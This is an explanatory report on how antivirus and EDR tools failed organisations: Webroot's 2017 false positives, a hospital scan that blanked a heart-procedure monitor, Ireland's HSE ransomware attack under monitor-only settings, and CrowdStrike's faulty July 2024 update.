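Webroot first posted instructions on its support forum, where only people who went looking would find them. It emailed registered MSP administrators on 25 April and published a blog announcement a day after the faulty rule. Mike Malloy, its executive vice president for products, told the trade magazine CRN that the company had been posting solutions since Monday afternoon and then contacting partners by phone and email. MSPs on the forum complained that they had learned of the problem from Twitter or from their own clients. In Australia, where 25 April was a public holiday, one poster wrote on Wednesday morning that the top level of the console had not shown some customers' infections, so the damage was discovered only when those customers rang.

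*W32.Trojan.Gen false positives* (2017) gave home users four steps: open the program, click the gear icon, choose the quarantine tab and press "Restore". The business instructions were written for readers who already knew the console and its policies. On Webroot's forum, a self-described "IT-outsider" trying to restore critical software for a doctor's office could not find the "Group Management" tab. A later post, apparently by the same person, listed the only tabs on the screen as PC Security, Mobile Security and Passwords. Those tabs seem to belong to the home version, in which case the four steps might have been enough.

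Even managed service providers (MSPs) had trouble understanding Webroot's wording. Webroot wrote that it had rolled back the false positives and that, after a fix, "the agent should pick up the re-determinations and perform as normal". One customer asked whether the fix was already out, was still to come or was something customers had to apply themselves.

Customers who wanted the repair utility had to open a ticket and leave a phone number. A Webroot employee explained on the company's forum that support staff wanted to check quickly whether the person could use the tool, since some people ask for such tools without knowing what they are doing. MSPs resented the delay, and one complained of being offered a remote-assistance appointment instead of a download. The utility suited MSPs better because they could send it to all their computers with a script. For the doctor's office, the appointment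 might have been the most useful thing Webroot offered.

Some people did not suspect their antivirus when their computer broke. In a comment under Webroot's announcement, one reader said they had spent two weeks getting one computer to work and almost four on a laptop, after technicians at several shops had failed to help. All the program files were gone. The reader had not thought to check Webroot because it was "the one program I never had to worry about".

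### MSPs as first responders

For many small firms, a technician at their MSP dealt with the quarantined programs. CRN's *Webroot Update Crisis Gives MSPs A Chance To Step Up* describes how this went at Wheelhouse IT, a Florida company that ran Webroot on about 4,000 endpoints. Around a dozen of its clients had serious problems. Its help desk managers fixed these problems by hand and did preventive work for the other clients. Chris Johnson, its director of compliance and security services, praised Webroot's speed and openness, which few people on the forum did. But he concluded that MSPs couldn't assume a vendor could "push a button and remediate".

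Manual repair did not suit larger MSPs. One with more than 5,600 licences called it "a no go" on the forum, and iTnews' *Webroot bricks Windows PCs after flagging system files as malware* quotes another customer with over 3,000 client sites who asked how anyone was supposed to do it at that scale. A third MSP, with more than 200 sites across a 100-mile radius, had lost the server it used to manage and connect to its clients' computers, and most of its backup servers had problems too. It had to repair its own tools before it could help its clients. It wrote that one of them, a manufacturing plant, had stopped for many hours at a cost of $25,000 an hour.

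MSPs still face this risk. In May 2026, Kaseya (2026), which makes the remote-management tool Datto RMM, told customers that Microsoft Defender was wrongly quarantining part of the tool. In a report on a false positive that had disabled the tool, Kaseya said that affected computers could appear offline in the management portal and that customers had to repair them manually. An MSP may therefore lose the remote access it needs to reverse a quarantine.

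The MSPs that coped best could act on all their clients at once or had copies of the files elsewhere. One small MSP, with just over 100 endpoints, created a policy named "WR Screwup" that switched off real-time protection, and made every computer fetch it. By the next morning it had found one affected computer, restored the files and switched protection back on. It wasn't sure whether it had been quick or lucky. The rule had probably stopped spreading before the MSP heard about it, but computers with old verdicts might have kept quarantining files. The policy also left all its clients without real-time protection overnight.

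Another MSP put its clients into "silent audit" mode, in which the software records detections without acting on them, and recovered files from backups. A different customer wrote on Webroot's forum that it had deactivated the software everywhere on 25 April and reactivated it a day later, after reading that the problem was over. The software then tried to quarantine the same files again on the first server that had had trouble, but silent audit mode prevented it from doing so. The MSP that uninstalled Webroot from every computer it managed had only mild damage, to two servers and two workstations. It then had to ask on the forum whether it was safe to reinstall.

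At a manufacturing client of one managed service provider (MSP), Webroot had quarantined about 435 program files, and the engineering department had stopped work. The console's restore commands helped only partly. A capable employee on site was finding copies of the missing files elsewhere and pasting them into place, which the MSP called "long and tedious". A firm without such an employee would have had to wait for a technician.

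### How many computers

Metzger wrote that the number of affected computers was unknown, and Webroot claimed 30 million users at the time. Several forum posts support the view that the rule affected very few computers at most customers. One person who managed over 5,000 endpoints counted about nine affected, or fewer than one in 500. The small MSP had one in just over 100, and another customer had six computers and a server out of more than 150. But other customers reported hundreds or even thousands of affected endpoints, according to SecurityWeek's *Webroot Tags Windows Files, Facebook as Malicious*. The total can't be estimated from forum posts, since people with serious trouble had more reason to write.

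Even if the low counts were typical, they would be a poor measure of the harm, since a firm's one affected machine might be its server. One MSP wrote that most of its clients were fine but that one of the biggest had lost about seven hours of business because it could not process transactions. At another company, which had its own small IT department, the engineering and sales order departments had practically shut down.

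Small numbers at each client also add up for the MSP. In a hypothetical case where 50 clients each have four affected computers and each repair takes 15 minutes, the MSP needs 50 hours of technicians' time. Clients near the end of the queue would wait much longer than the repair itself takes. One forum user had in fact worked through more than 200 computers by the second day.

### The cause and Webroot's changes

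Webroot referred to a "rule error" and a "rule change" in its notices, and nothing in them suggests that a learned model made the mistake. Pascucci, in *How did Webroot's antivirus signature update create false positives?*, also thought a heuristics rule was involved, and discussed machine learning as a different approach that might reduce such incidents. Webroot did not say who wrote the rule or how it passed testing, so the fault is best described as a bad content update.

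Webroot originally announced that it had wrongly classified "a folder that is a known target for malware", but later changed this to say it had misidentified multiple files. The folder explanation does not fit the evidence well. kentko's log listed files in several folders on two drives, and a software maker whose program was disappearing from customers' computers pointed out that it used its own folder.

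Customers also asked why the antivirus had quarantined Windows files that carried Microsoft's digital signature, which shows who published a file and that nobody has altered it since. One customer said they had warned Webroot about this weakness a year earlier, but conceded that their proposal would have prevented only the damage to a test version of Windows, not the damage to an accounting program or a drawing package.

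In Webroot's *False Positive Issue* (2017), a press statement updated on 26 April, Malloy promised additional safeguards. The company had also promised to post a summary of the root cause on its forum. In August, someone considering the product for an MSP asked what had changed. Webroot listed several measures but did not explain the rule. It said it had strengthened its safeguards, without specifying how, and expanded the console's capacity to handle large numbers of commands. It was also sending warnings earlier and more often.

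The list also included new certification courses, because Webroot had noticed that customers who knew the product better recovered faster. The courses could help an MSP's technicians, but an office manager is unlikely to take a course in one antivirus product. Webroot did not mention staged rollouts, or the single command customers had asked for on the first day to restore a wrongly quarantined program at every site.

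## Two configuration errors in hospitals, 2016 and 2021

In two hospital cases, security software worked as configured, but the configuration was wrong. At an American hospital in 2016, antivirus software scanned a computer during a heart procedure, and the doctors' monitor went black. In Ireland in 2021, antivirus software detected an attacker's tools on a health service computer but let them run because it was set to record threats without blocking them.

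### A scan during a heart procedure

On 8 February 2016, doctors at a US hospital were performing a cardiac catheterisation, in which they pass a thin tube through a blood vessel into the heart. They followed the patient's vital signs on Merge Hemo, a system made by Merge Healthcare. According to ICIJ's *Merge Hemo Programmable diagnostic computer*, an entry in an investigative journalists' database of medical devices, the system's patient data module takes the readings and sends them over a serial connection to a monitor PC, which displays them.

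In the middle of the procedure, the PC lost contact with another part of the software and the screen went black. The patient stayed sedated for about five minutes while staff restarted the application, according to the incident report quoted in IBTimes UK's *Heart surgery patient left at risk after computers crash during operation*. The team then completed the procedure. Merge told the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that such a failure could harm a patient by delaying care, but did not report any harm to this patient.

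Merge found that antivirus software had been scanning the computer every hour. An hourly scan has an even chance of starting during a 30-minute procedure and is certain to start during an hour-long one, while a nightly scan would coincide only with emergency procedures.

As a scan reads through files, it takes disk and processor time from other programs, and it may briefly lock a file that another program needs. On an office computer this might only slow a spreadsheet, but the monitor PC had to show a patient's heart readings as they arrived. The software also checked far more than it needed to. The HIPAA Journal's *Anti-Malware Scan Stops Cardiac Catheterization Procedure* reports that it scanned every file, including patient data and medical images.

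Merge's instructions called for exclusions, which tell a security tool not to check a particular file, folder, file type or program. According to guidelines quoted by Healthcare Dive, Merge told customers to scan only "the potentially vulnerable files" and to skip images and patient data. Skipping images saves a lot of scanning at little risk, because attackers mostly need to run a program and an X-ray image is not one. Excluding a whole folder is riskier, because an attacker can put a program in it.

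The antivirus company ESET pointed out that nobody had set the software not to scan while the device was in use. Excluding files would not have changed when the scans ran, but an operator could fix the timing with a different schedule and still scan every file.

### How far to trust Merge's explanation

Merge concluded that the hospital had not followed its instructions and that nothing indicated a product malfunction. IBTimes UK attributes this conclusion to an FDA investigation, but Softpedia explains that Merge investigated the incident itself and filed the report. Under the FDA's system, hospitals and doctors normally tell the manufacturer about a problem, and the manufacturer has to investigate and report it.

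A manufacturer therefore judges its own product. KFF Health News reviewed more than 4,500 reports about a heart pump from the same FDA database. In nearly 90% of them, the pump's maker, Thoratec, had reported no problem with the device or its use. Those reports concern a different company and may well be accurate, but they show that manufacturers very often report no malfunction when they investigate their own products.

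Merge's record gives some further reason for caution. According to FDAnews' *FDA Hands Merge Healthcare Warning Letter* (2015), the FDA sent the company a letter on 30 September 2015 criticising it for failing to report a device correction or removal, in connection with two notices about Merge Hemo. Seven weeks after the black screen, Merge began recalling 18 versions of the software, including 9.40.1, the version that The HIPAA Journal names in the incident. According to the FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Merge Hemo software* (2017), the monitor sometimes failed to communicate with the client PC when staff switched the system on. The FDA attributed this to software design, and 242 sites potentially had the affected versions.

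The recalled fault occurred at start-up, so it does not refute Merge's explanation of the mid-procedure failure. But both faults broke communication between parts of the same system. Hourly scans would also have coincided with most procedures in that room, so it is odd that only one black screen was reported. The schedule may have been new, or the scans may usually have been harmless. The scan probably triggered the failure, and sturdier software might have survived it.

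### Monitor mode at Ireland's Health Service Executive

The Health Service Executive (HSE) runs Ireland's public health services, with about 130,000 staff, 54 acute hospitals and more than 70,000 devices. Despite its size, it had very little security expertise. In *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), a review commissioned by the HSE's board, PwC counted the equivalent of about 15 full-time staff in cyber security roles, two of them students. Most had a background in general IT. At the same ratio of security staff to employees, a 40-person firm would have about 11 minutes of a security worker's time per week.

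Nobody at senior level was responsible for cyber security. The information security manager was busy with the COVID-19 vaccination system, and much of the work fell to general IT staff. One interviewee told PwC that "security is not in my job description but I do it part time".

The attack began on 18 March 2021, when an employee opened a malicious Excel file that had arrived by email two days earlier. On 31 March the antivirus software on that computer detected Cobalt Strike and Mimikatz, two tools commonly used by ransomware groups. Cobalt Strike is a commercial program for rehearsing attacks, which criminals use to control computers remotely. Mimikatz extracts passwords from Windows. The software detected both even though it had not received new detection data for over a year, but it did not block them because it was in monitor mode, similar to the "silent audit" mode that one MSP used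 during the Webroot incident.

Microsoft's semi-automated levels propose an action for approval, but monitor mode only raised an alert, so somebody had to notice it and decide what to do. PwC found that the antivirus on the HSE's servers was also set only to monitor threats, and that nobody watched its alerts around the clock. In its timeline and its findings on the HSE's preparedness, PwC gives no reason for the choice of monitor mode.

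The attacker did little between 1 April and 6 May, then moved quickly. PwC identifies the hospitals only by letter. Hospitals A and C were voluntary hospitals, which are independently owned but receive state funds, and they shared the HSE's network.

| Date in 2021 | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 31 March | Antivirus detected Cobalt Strike and Mimikatz on the first infected computer | No block and no investigation |
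| 7 May | Antivirus detected Cobalt Strike on six HSE servers | The HSE did not notice until its security provider wrote on 12 May |
| 10 May | Hospital C suspected malicious activity and asked its own provider about Cobalt Strike alerts | The provider answered that "the risk is low here", and the hospital did not investigate |
| 12 May | The HSE's provider emailed about alerts on two servers and asked for a full scan | The HSE ran the scans that day |
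| 12 May, evening | Hospital A told the HSE of an attack that seemed to come from the HSE's network | The HSE wrongly concluded the next day that Hospital A was the source |
| 13 May | The HSE's provider reported unhandled threats on at least 16 systems | The security team asked for the servers to be restarted |
| 14 May, 1 a.m. | The attacker ran the Conti ransomware | The HSE shut down all its IT systems that morning |

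A full scan and a restart are sensible responses to a stray infected file, but Cobalt Strike on several servers usually means that a person is controlling them and can return after a restart. PwC blamed the failure to understand the alerts on insufficient expertise and the lack of any procedure for responding to them. The HSE had a contract for an outside "critical incident response service" but did not use it.

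The HSE's management told PwC that the ransomware had encrypted 80% of the IT environment. On the first morning, 31 of the 54 acute hospitals cancelled at least some services, and radiotherapy stopped at five centres. Staff went back to pen and paper. One surgeon phoned a family doctor to ask where a patient due for surgery was. The patient had already had the operation. PwC could not establish the overall effect on patients, partly because hospitals still had a backlog of paper records and partly because the pandemic was also disrupting care.

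Recovery took until 21 September, even though the attackers released a decryption key after six days. The HSE took 130 days to restore service, compared with an average of 70, according to the Irish Comptroller and Auditor General's *Financial impact of cyber security attack* (2022). It had taken 57 days to detect the attack, compared with an average of 207, but it discovered the attack only when the ransomware ran, so this figure is a poor measure of its vigilance. The attack cost more than €80 million, according to NetSec.news' *Ransomware Attack on HSE in Ireland Has Cost More Than €80 Million*.

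### Would blocking have prevented the attack?

Blocking the two tools on 31 March would have interrupted the attacker 44 days before the ransomware ran, but it might not have stopped the attack. The attacker already controlled the computer and could have tried other tools, and PwC considered antivirus software alone insufficient against groups of this kind.

Two other organisations targeted by the attacker did better because people acted on the alerts. Hospital A's antivirus deleted malware on several systems, but the hospital also hired incident responders, reset 4,500 passwords and changed its firewall settings. The Department of Health called in responders who installed EDR software on most of its systems, and that software blocked the ransomware on most of them. PwC judged that a similar response by the HSE would probably have prevented the widespread encryption. The HSE's failure to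 act on warnings is therefore a better-supported cause than the monitor mode setting, which mattered because it left the response to people who didn't understand the alerts.

Hospital C's situation was closer to that of a small firm. The hospital noticed something suspicious, asked a specialist and followed the advice. Its provider thought the antivirus had dealt with the threat, but PwC's timeline shows that the software had failed to quarantine the files. Even a successful quarantine would not have explained how an attacker's tool got onto the hospital's systems. Four days later the ransomware ran there too. An office manager who reads "threat removed" on a fully automated tool could easily draw the same conclusion as the provider, and would have even less reason to doubt it if a professional had agreed.

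### Why the operator cannot see which error they are making

The American hospital needed less scanning, and the HSE needed more blocking. It would be unsafe for an operator to add exclusions based only on the first case or remove them based only on the second, because every exclusion or monitor-only setting prevents some false positives and lets some attacks through. The operator also gets very different feedback about the two errors.

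| Setting | If the program is harmless | If the program is malicious | What the operator sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block | The program stops working | The tool stops it | An alert, and probably a complaint if the program was harmless |
| Monitor only | The program keeps working | The attack continues | The same kind of alert in both cases |
| Exclusion | The program keeps working | The attack continues | Nothing in either case |

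Staff notice within minutes when a tool blocks something they need, but nobody complains about a gap in protection until someone exploits it, and most gaps go unexploited for years. An operator who responds to complaints will therefore keep adding exclusions and rarely find a reason to remove one.

Suppose a security tool wrongly blocks a firm's accounting program twice a year, at a cost of £500 each time. Excluding the program's folder from the tool's checks saves £1,000 a year. The exclusion is worthwhile if it raises the yearly chance of an attack costing £100,000 by half a percentage point, which costs £500 a year on average, but not if it raises the chance by two points, which costs £2,000.

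The office manager can't easily tell these cases apart by waiting. The firm has a 95% chance of getting through ten years without an extra attack with the good exclusion, and an 82% chance with the bad one. In most firms, the manager would see only fewer interruptions over those ten years with either exclusion, and would be confident in it.

Monitor-only mode at least leaves a record, which makes it useful for testing. Everykey's *How to harden your endpoints without breaking your workflow*, a vendor's guide, recommends starting in this mode, then testing blocking on at least 5% of computers before using it everywhere. AV-Comparatives, a test laboratory, also used the mode with a Bitdefender product in its *EDR Detection Validation Certification Test 2026* (2026), so that the testers could follow a 14-stage attack from start to finish.

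Such a trial works only if someone reads the alerts, corrects the false ones and then turns on blocking. A large firm can assign an analyst to do this, but a small organisation may have no one available and so may never end the trial.

An operator can often reduce the conflict by making the exception smaller. Excluding only the image files in a folder keeps the programs there protected, and moving a scan to the night keeps every file protected. Cyber Advisors' *Avoiding EDR Blind Spots on Laptops & Servers* recommends few exclusions for this reason, and different blocking settings for different kinds of computer. But someone has to know which files a program needs and what each computer is for, and an office manager may know much more about what the computers are for than about the files.

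### How often security tools are misconfigured

Good figures on this are scarce. Reach Security (2026), a vendor, puts missing tamper protection first in a list of ten misconfigurations it expected to see that year. Tamper protection stops users or malware with administrator rights from switching off the security tool. Reach says that "many endpoints" lack it, but gives no percentage. It also repeats a claim that misconfigurations cause 80% of security exposures. Even if true, that figure would describe the causes of exposures, not the share of security tools with a wrong setting.

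The evidence of pressure to weaken settings is somewhat better. In a survey by the training organisation SANS, as summarised by the security vendor OPSWAT, 73% of respondents cited rising false positives. About 90% used automated detection, but only 13% had adopted fully automated response. Most respondents came from organisations with security teams, so the figures are weak evidence about small firms, and they don't show how many of the cautious settings were mistakes.

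### Who should have known

In the Merge Hemo case, the antivirus vendor had the least information, because it sold a general product and could not know that a particular PC was displaying a patient's heart readings. It could warn clearly about scanning during critical work, but someone still had to configure the software to recognize which work was critical.

Merge knew more than the hospital did, since it had written the guidelines and so understood that ordinary scans could disrupt its system. It could have addressed the problem for every customer at once, for example by supplying a ready-made settings file, checking for unsuitable antivirus settings at start-up, or designing the software to cope with a busy PC. An instruction in a manual was cheaper, but it relied on every hospital to find it and apply it correctly.

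Only the hospital could have seen the actual schedule, and if Merge's account is right, the hospital made the immediate mistake. But the people who install antivirus software in a hospital are often not the people who receive the manual for a heart monitor, and neither group may realise that the other has information it needs. Healthcare Dive adds that medical devices often come with antivirus software already installed and that certification rules prevent customers from modifying the device's software. In those cases, the manufacturer has to get the settings right.

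At the HSE, the antivirus software had correctly identified the attacker's tools. Its vendor could have made it much harder to overlook a serious threat that had been left running, though nobody can now tell how visible the first alert was. The ransomware encrypted the server that collected the antivirus alerts, so the HSE could not establish which detections had reached its central console. The security provider noticed the later alerts and sent emails with the subject "Threat not handled". The first email came five days after the detections on the servers and asked only for a scan.

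Most of the responsibility lies with the HSE's leadership. A presentation to its board in November 2020 had listed many known security weaknesses, and the HSE's risk register rated a cyber attack as likely. PwC found that the board had not received a full account of how serious the exposure was. The emails that security staff read in May contained the warning, but the HSE had given the job to people without the training to recognise it.

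## CrowdStrike's faulty update of July 2024

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a content update that crashed millions of Windows computers at airlines, banks, hospitals and other organisations. Its customers had not chosen a wrong setting, unlike the two health organisations in the previous cases. Some had set the software to hold back new versions, but that setting did not cover content updates. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. Many computers recovered after a restart or two, while others crashed at every restart until someone deleted a file by hand.

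Microsoft estimated that the update had hit 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines (*Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage*, 2024). It said the disruption was wide because many enterprises that run critical services use CrowdStrike's software.

### Twenty-one fields and twenty values

CrowdStrike's main product, Falcon, is an EDR tool, and the part of it that runs on each computer is called the sensor. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the sensor detects attacks by combining a template with rules. The template is part of the program and lists the fields that a rule can check. The rules arrive separately from CrowdStrike's servers in numbered "channel files", and each rule fills in the template's fields with patterns to look for. According to CrowdStrike's *Technical Details* (2024), the company updates channel files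 several times a day.

In February 2024, CrowdStrike added a template for named pipes, which Windows programs use to exchange data and attackers use when controlling a computer remotely. Channel File 291 contained the template's rules. The template defined 21 fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values.

For almost five months this did no harm. Every rule had a wildcard (which accepts any value) in the 21st field, so the sensor never looked up a 21st value. On 19 July, CrowdStrike released two more rules, one of which had a real pattern in that field. At the next named-pipe event, the sensor read the memory just past the end of its 20 values (an out-of-bounds read) and treated the contents as the address of a piece of text. In the crash that CrowdStrike analysed, the address did not lead to valid memory. Windows stopped the computer and showed its blue error screen.

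CrowdStrike had several chances to notice the mismatch.

| When | Check | Why it missed the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Before the February release | 12 automated test cases for the new template | Every test rule had a wildcard in the 21st field |
| 5 March | A stress test on a variety of systems | The test rule accepted any value |
| 5 March to 24 April | Four rules in use on customers' computers | None of them used the 21st field |
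| 19 July | The Content Validator, a program that checks new rules before release | It assumed that the sensor would supply 21 values |

According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released the July rules because of the March stress test, its trust in the validator and the success of earlier releases. Those releases were much weaker evidence than they seemed, because all four earlier rules skipped the 21st field and so could not show what would happen when a fifth used it. CrowdStrike has since added tests for every new rule, which suggests that it had not run the fifth on a working sensor before release.

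An error in ordinary program code and a content update that CrowdStrike had not tested properly caused the crash. No AI model made a wrong judgement. CrowdStrike describes the rules in the update as behavioural heuristics, separate from the learned models in its sensor, and its detection engineers write them. The sensor crashed while comparing values, before it could judge anything harmful or harmless, so the incident was neither a false positive nor a false negative. A more accurate detection model would not have prevented it.

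### Why the crash came back at each restart

The kernel is the core of the operating system and manages memory, disks and every other program. Windows can close an ordinary program that reads invalid memory and keep running, but when code inside the kernel does the same, Windows halts the whole machine because the kernel may no longer be reliable. Falcon runs partly in the kernel, through a driver, so that it can detect and block program launches and file changes anywhere on the computer.

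That driver loads early in start-up so that it can catch malware that launches before ordinary programs do. The faulty channel file stayed on the disk after a crash, so when the computer restarted, the driver read the file again and crashed the machine at the next named-pipe event. A restore command of the kind Webroot's customers sent in 2017 might not have worked, because the computer could crash before receiving it.

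Some computers stayed on long enough between crashes to download the corrected file. CrowdStrike therefore advised customers to try restarting first, preferably with a network cable plugged in, because a wired computer gets online much faster than one using wifi.

### The setting that did not apply

Falcon had a setting that appeared to guard against bad updates. Customers could keep any group of computers one version behind the newest sensor (N-1) or two versions behind (N-2), so that other customers would run into any faults first. A staff guide from Mount Holyoke College, a small American college, gives N-1 as the default and says it usually keeps a computer on a version not much more than 30 days old.

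The setting controlled only the version of the sensor program. Channel files came straight from CrowdStrike's servers, so a hospital's most delicate server, held two versions behind the latest (N-2), could receive the new rule as soon as a test laptop did. Every sensor from version 7.11 onwards was vulnerable, and that version was already 142 days old. If new versions came out about once a month, even N-2 computers would have been running a version with the faulty template.

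Delaying new program versions could not have exposed this fault, even though it was in the program itself. A delay helps when somebody else runs the faulty code first and it fails. Customers had been running this code since February without trouble, because no rule had triggered the fault until a new one caused the crash in July.

An operator who had chosen N-2 could reasonably have told the firm's director that security updates were delayed, although the delay covered only the sensor and not its rules. CrowdStrike accurately wrote in its review that customers had "complete control" over the sensor, but it takes some technical knowledge to see that the sensor and its rules are different things. Similarly, Microsoft's antivirus could quarantine files without waiting for the approval that the automation level seemed to require.

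For someone without security training, the most useful lesson of the incident is to find out what a setting leaves out, because its name describes only what it covers. For updates, that means asking the vendor or MSP which changes can still reach a computer when the delay is on. In early July 2024, a correct answer would have been that new detection rules could arrive several times a day and that customers could not delay them. Knowing this, the operator could have kept a spare computer without Falcon installed or made sure that payroll could run if the server was down.

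### Repairing a computer by hand

If restarting did not help, someone had to go to the computer. CrowdStrike's *Statement on Falcon Content Update for Windows Hosts* gives the steps:

1. Start the computer in Safe Mode, in which Windows loads only essential components, or in the Windows Recovery Environment, a small separate system for repairs.
2. Enter the recovery key if BitLocker, the disk encryption built into Windows, asks for it.
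3. Open the CrowdStrike folder among the Windows drivers.
4. Delete the file whose name begins with "C-00000291" and ends in ".sys".
5. Restart normally.

A technician would find this easy but tedious, while an office manager would probably never have seen Safe Mode and might not have the administrator password. People also learn never to do things like the fourth step, because deleting the wrong file from the Windows drivers folder can stop a computer from starting.

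The recovery key could be a bigger obstacle. It is a 48-digit number that Windows creates when it encrypts the disk, and without it the files are unreadable. A firm that keeps its keys in an online account can look them up on a phone, but if the only copy is on a server that has also crashed, nobody can get to it. In some firms, nobody will know that the disks are encrypted until they see the blue screen for entering the key.

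CrowdStrike wrote its help mostly for organisations with IT staff. Its *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) linked to key-recovery manuals for several systems that larger organisations use to manage their computers. It also had a video for people repairing their own laptops, which they were to follow "if directed to do so by your organization's IT department". In a 40-person firm with no IT department, the office manager would have to make that decision. On 22 July, three days after the crash, CrowdStrike introduced automated repair methods. On 23 July it added the faulty version of its own file to Falcon's list of known bad files, so that affected computers with a strong network connection might recover without anyone repairing them in person.

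Anyone looking for instructions also had to avoid false ones. By 22 July, CrowdStrike had found criminals distributing malware through a fake recovery manual, and it later found a fake update. A firm with an IT department could tell its staff to take instructions only from that department, but an office manager searching the web on a phone had to judge which page was genuine. This was harder because the genuine advice was to delete a system file, which could itself seem suspicious.

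### What the repair took at a rural health system

The most detailed account of the repair work comes from ECU Health, a rural health system in North Carolina with nine hospitals and 185 clinics. Dennis, Evans and colleagues (2025), in *Resilience in the Face of Disruption*, counted 8,647 crashes there, equivalent to about 60% of its 14,500 devices. Once the corrected file was available, a restart fixed most of them, and ECU Health told staff to restart twice. Technicians had to repair 729 remaining devices by hand and wipe and reinstall about 250 others.

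If a firm with 40 computers had crashes at the same rate, 24 of its machines would have failed and two would have needed repair by hand. ECU Health's technicians used Safe Mode to recover the servers that keep their own data and settings, while servers that load a fresh copy of their software at each start needed only a restart. A small firm's single server almost certainly keeps its own data and settings, so it may well have been one of the two machines that needed repair by hand.

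ECU Health also had resources that small organisations lack. Its central IT division had traced the crashes to CrowdStrike by 4:45 a.m., a little over three hours after the first reports. It opened a command centre at every hospital and sent specialists in clinical computing to the wards, where they put sticky notes on broken computers so that nobody reported them twice. The systemwide command centre closed about 30 hours after the first crashes. Dennis and colleagues still criticise the response because the IT executive on call did not hear of the problem for two hours.

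An MSP could supply this expertise to a small firm, but not as quickly as usual. Its technicians normally connect to clients' computers over the internet, which is impossible if Windows will not start. They would have had to drive to each client or talk someone through Safe Mode over the phone while their other Falcon clients waited.

### Recovery and the effect on hospitals

CrowdStrike measured the recovery by comparing the number of Windows sensors online with the number the week before. The figure was above 97% by the afternoon of 24 July, Pacific time, and about 99% by 29 July. The company says it normally varies by about 1% from week to week. These percentages make the recovery look a little faster than it was, because they include computers that never crashed. If half of all sensors had gone down, a 3% shortfall on 24 July would mean that 6% of the crashed computers were still down.

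Independent researchers were already scanning American hospitals' internet addresses to detect ransomware attacks, so they had two weeks of data from before the crash. They checked every few hours whether each hospital's online services responded. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, *JAMA Network Open*, 2025) reports that 759 of the 2,232 hospitals with available data (34%) had disruptions immediately after the update.

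The team then tried to identify the purpose of each of 1,098 disrupted services. It classed 239 of them (22%) as patient-facing, including systems for viewing scans, reading health records and monitoring unborn babies. Another 169 supported the running of the hospital, such as staff rotas, and 58 served research. The rest, more than half of the total, were irrelevant to patients or impossible to identify. Of the services with a recovery time in the address scans, 58% were back within six hours and 8% took more than 48 hours.

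The scans can show that a service stopped responding but not why, and some hospital services fail on any given day. The researchers also checked the connections through which other software requests patient records. An average of six of these failed per day in the fortnight before the update, compared with 128 on the day itself, a jump too large for ordinary breakdowns to explain. The study did not measure harm to patients, and a hospital may have kept working through a backup that the scans could not see. The study also drew mainly on hospitals that use Epic's records system.

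There is very little evidence on small organisations. Neither Microsoft nor CrowdStrike broke down its figures by customer size. ECU Health runs small hospitals and clinics, but its central IT division repaired their computers. Healthcare Brew's *Checking in on Mass General Brigham two years after the CrowdStrike outage* describes another well-documented case, but at the largest health system in Massachusetts, where 45,000 computers crashed and staff had to write on paper. Small firms were probably a modest share of the total, given CrowdStrike's customers, but nobody seems to have published how the affected ones restored their computers.

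Timing must have spared some of them, because computers that were off or offline during the 78 minutes never received the faulty file. In Britain, the period ran from 5:09 to 6:27 on a Friday morning, when most office computers are off but servers are usually on. In Sydney, it began at 2:09 in the afternoon. Other small organisations were affected even though they did not use Falcon. Several of the largest American laboratory companies had delays or could not process results, according to Tully and colleagues, and a clinic waiting for a blood test had no way to fix that.

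### Staged rollout and control over timing

CrowdStrike fixed the fault within weeks by correcting the number of values, making the sensor check the length of the list before reading from it, and changing the validator. More importantly, it began releasing new rules in stages. Each rule now goes first to a small test group, then to wider and wider "rings" of computers, with a pause at each stage while CrowdStrike checks for crashes, surges in false positives and slow performance. It had previously done this for new versions of the sensor but not for rules.

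If the first ring had contained 1% of the computers that crashed in July 2024, about 85,000 would have gone down instead of 8.5 million, and CrowdStrike could have stopped the rollout there. Staged rollouts suit small organisations because they protect them without requiring any work. They are less dependable against a false positive on an uncommon program, such as a dental practice's X-ray viewer, because the program may not be installed on any computer in the first ring. A crash shows up in that ring because it affects almost any computer.

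CrowdStrike has also tried to remove the need for manual repairs. According to CrowdStrike's *One Year Later*, the sensor can now detect when a computer is crashing repeatedly and switch to a safe mode by itself.

Customers have gained some control over when new rules arrive. Euronews (2025) reported that they could set different schedules for test systems and critical ones, and VentureBeat's *How CrowdStrike's 78-minute outage reshaped enterprise cybersecurity* adds that they could "pin" content to a particular release. By 2026, customers could receive a category of content early, receive it at general release or pause it, according to CrowdStrike's *default content update policy*. They can also add a delay in hours. A two-hour delay would have been enough to avoid the faulty update in July 2024, but a fault may take longer to show up in a staged rollout because fewer computers receive it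 at first.

These controls could mislead an operator much as the old one did. CrowdStrike's *content update policy*, from its developer documentation, includes a "conservative" example for critical systems that delays three categories of content by 24 to 72 hours but does not delay "rapid response". CrowdStrike's *content update policies* describes that category as lists of items to allow or block, which suggests that rules like those in Channel File 291, the file that caused the crash, now fall under another heading. In 2024, however, CrowdStrike called those rules "Rapid Response Content". An operator who had read the 2024 reports carefully could therefore think the example leaves out the kind of content that caused the crash, and could easily delay the wrong category.

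Delaying updates also carries a risk, since a rule written for an attack already under way arrives later. Pausing them is riskier still if nobody remembers to resume them. The antivirus software at Ireland's HSE had gone more than a year without new detection data when the HSE was attacked. For a firm without security staff, CrowdStrike's own staged rollout plus a delay of a few hours on the server is probably better than a long delay on every machine.

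### Moving security tools out of the kernel

Microsoft is also working to prevent a fault in a security tool from stopping the whole computer. *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025) announced a private trial of a system that lets such tools run in user mode, where ordinary programs run. If a tool fails there, Windows can close it and keep running. Microsoft also tightened its rules for security vendors in its partner programme. SecurityWeek quotes the requirement that their updates "must be gradual", with monitoring and release in rings, or successive groups of computers. According to Channel Dive, about 100 companies belong to the programme, but only about a dozen were working closely with Microsoft on the kernel changes.

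The new Windows endpoint security platform became generally available on Windows 11 on 17 November 2026. It lets security tools monitor and block activity involving files, programs and the Windows registry without running their own code in the kernel. Windows also has recovery mechanisms meant to restore the computer if a tool or one of its rules causes problems at start-up.

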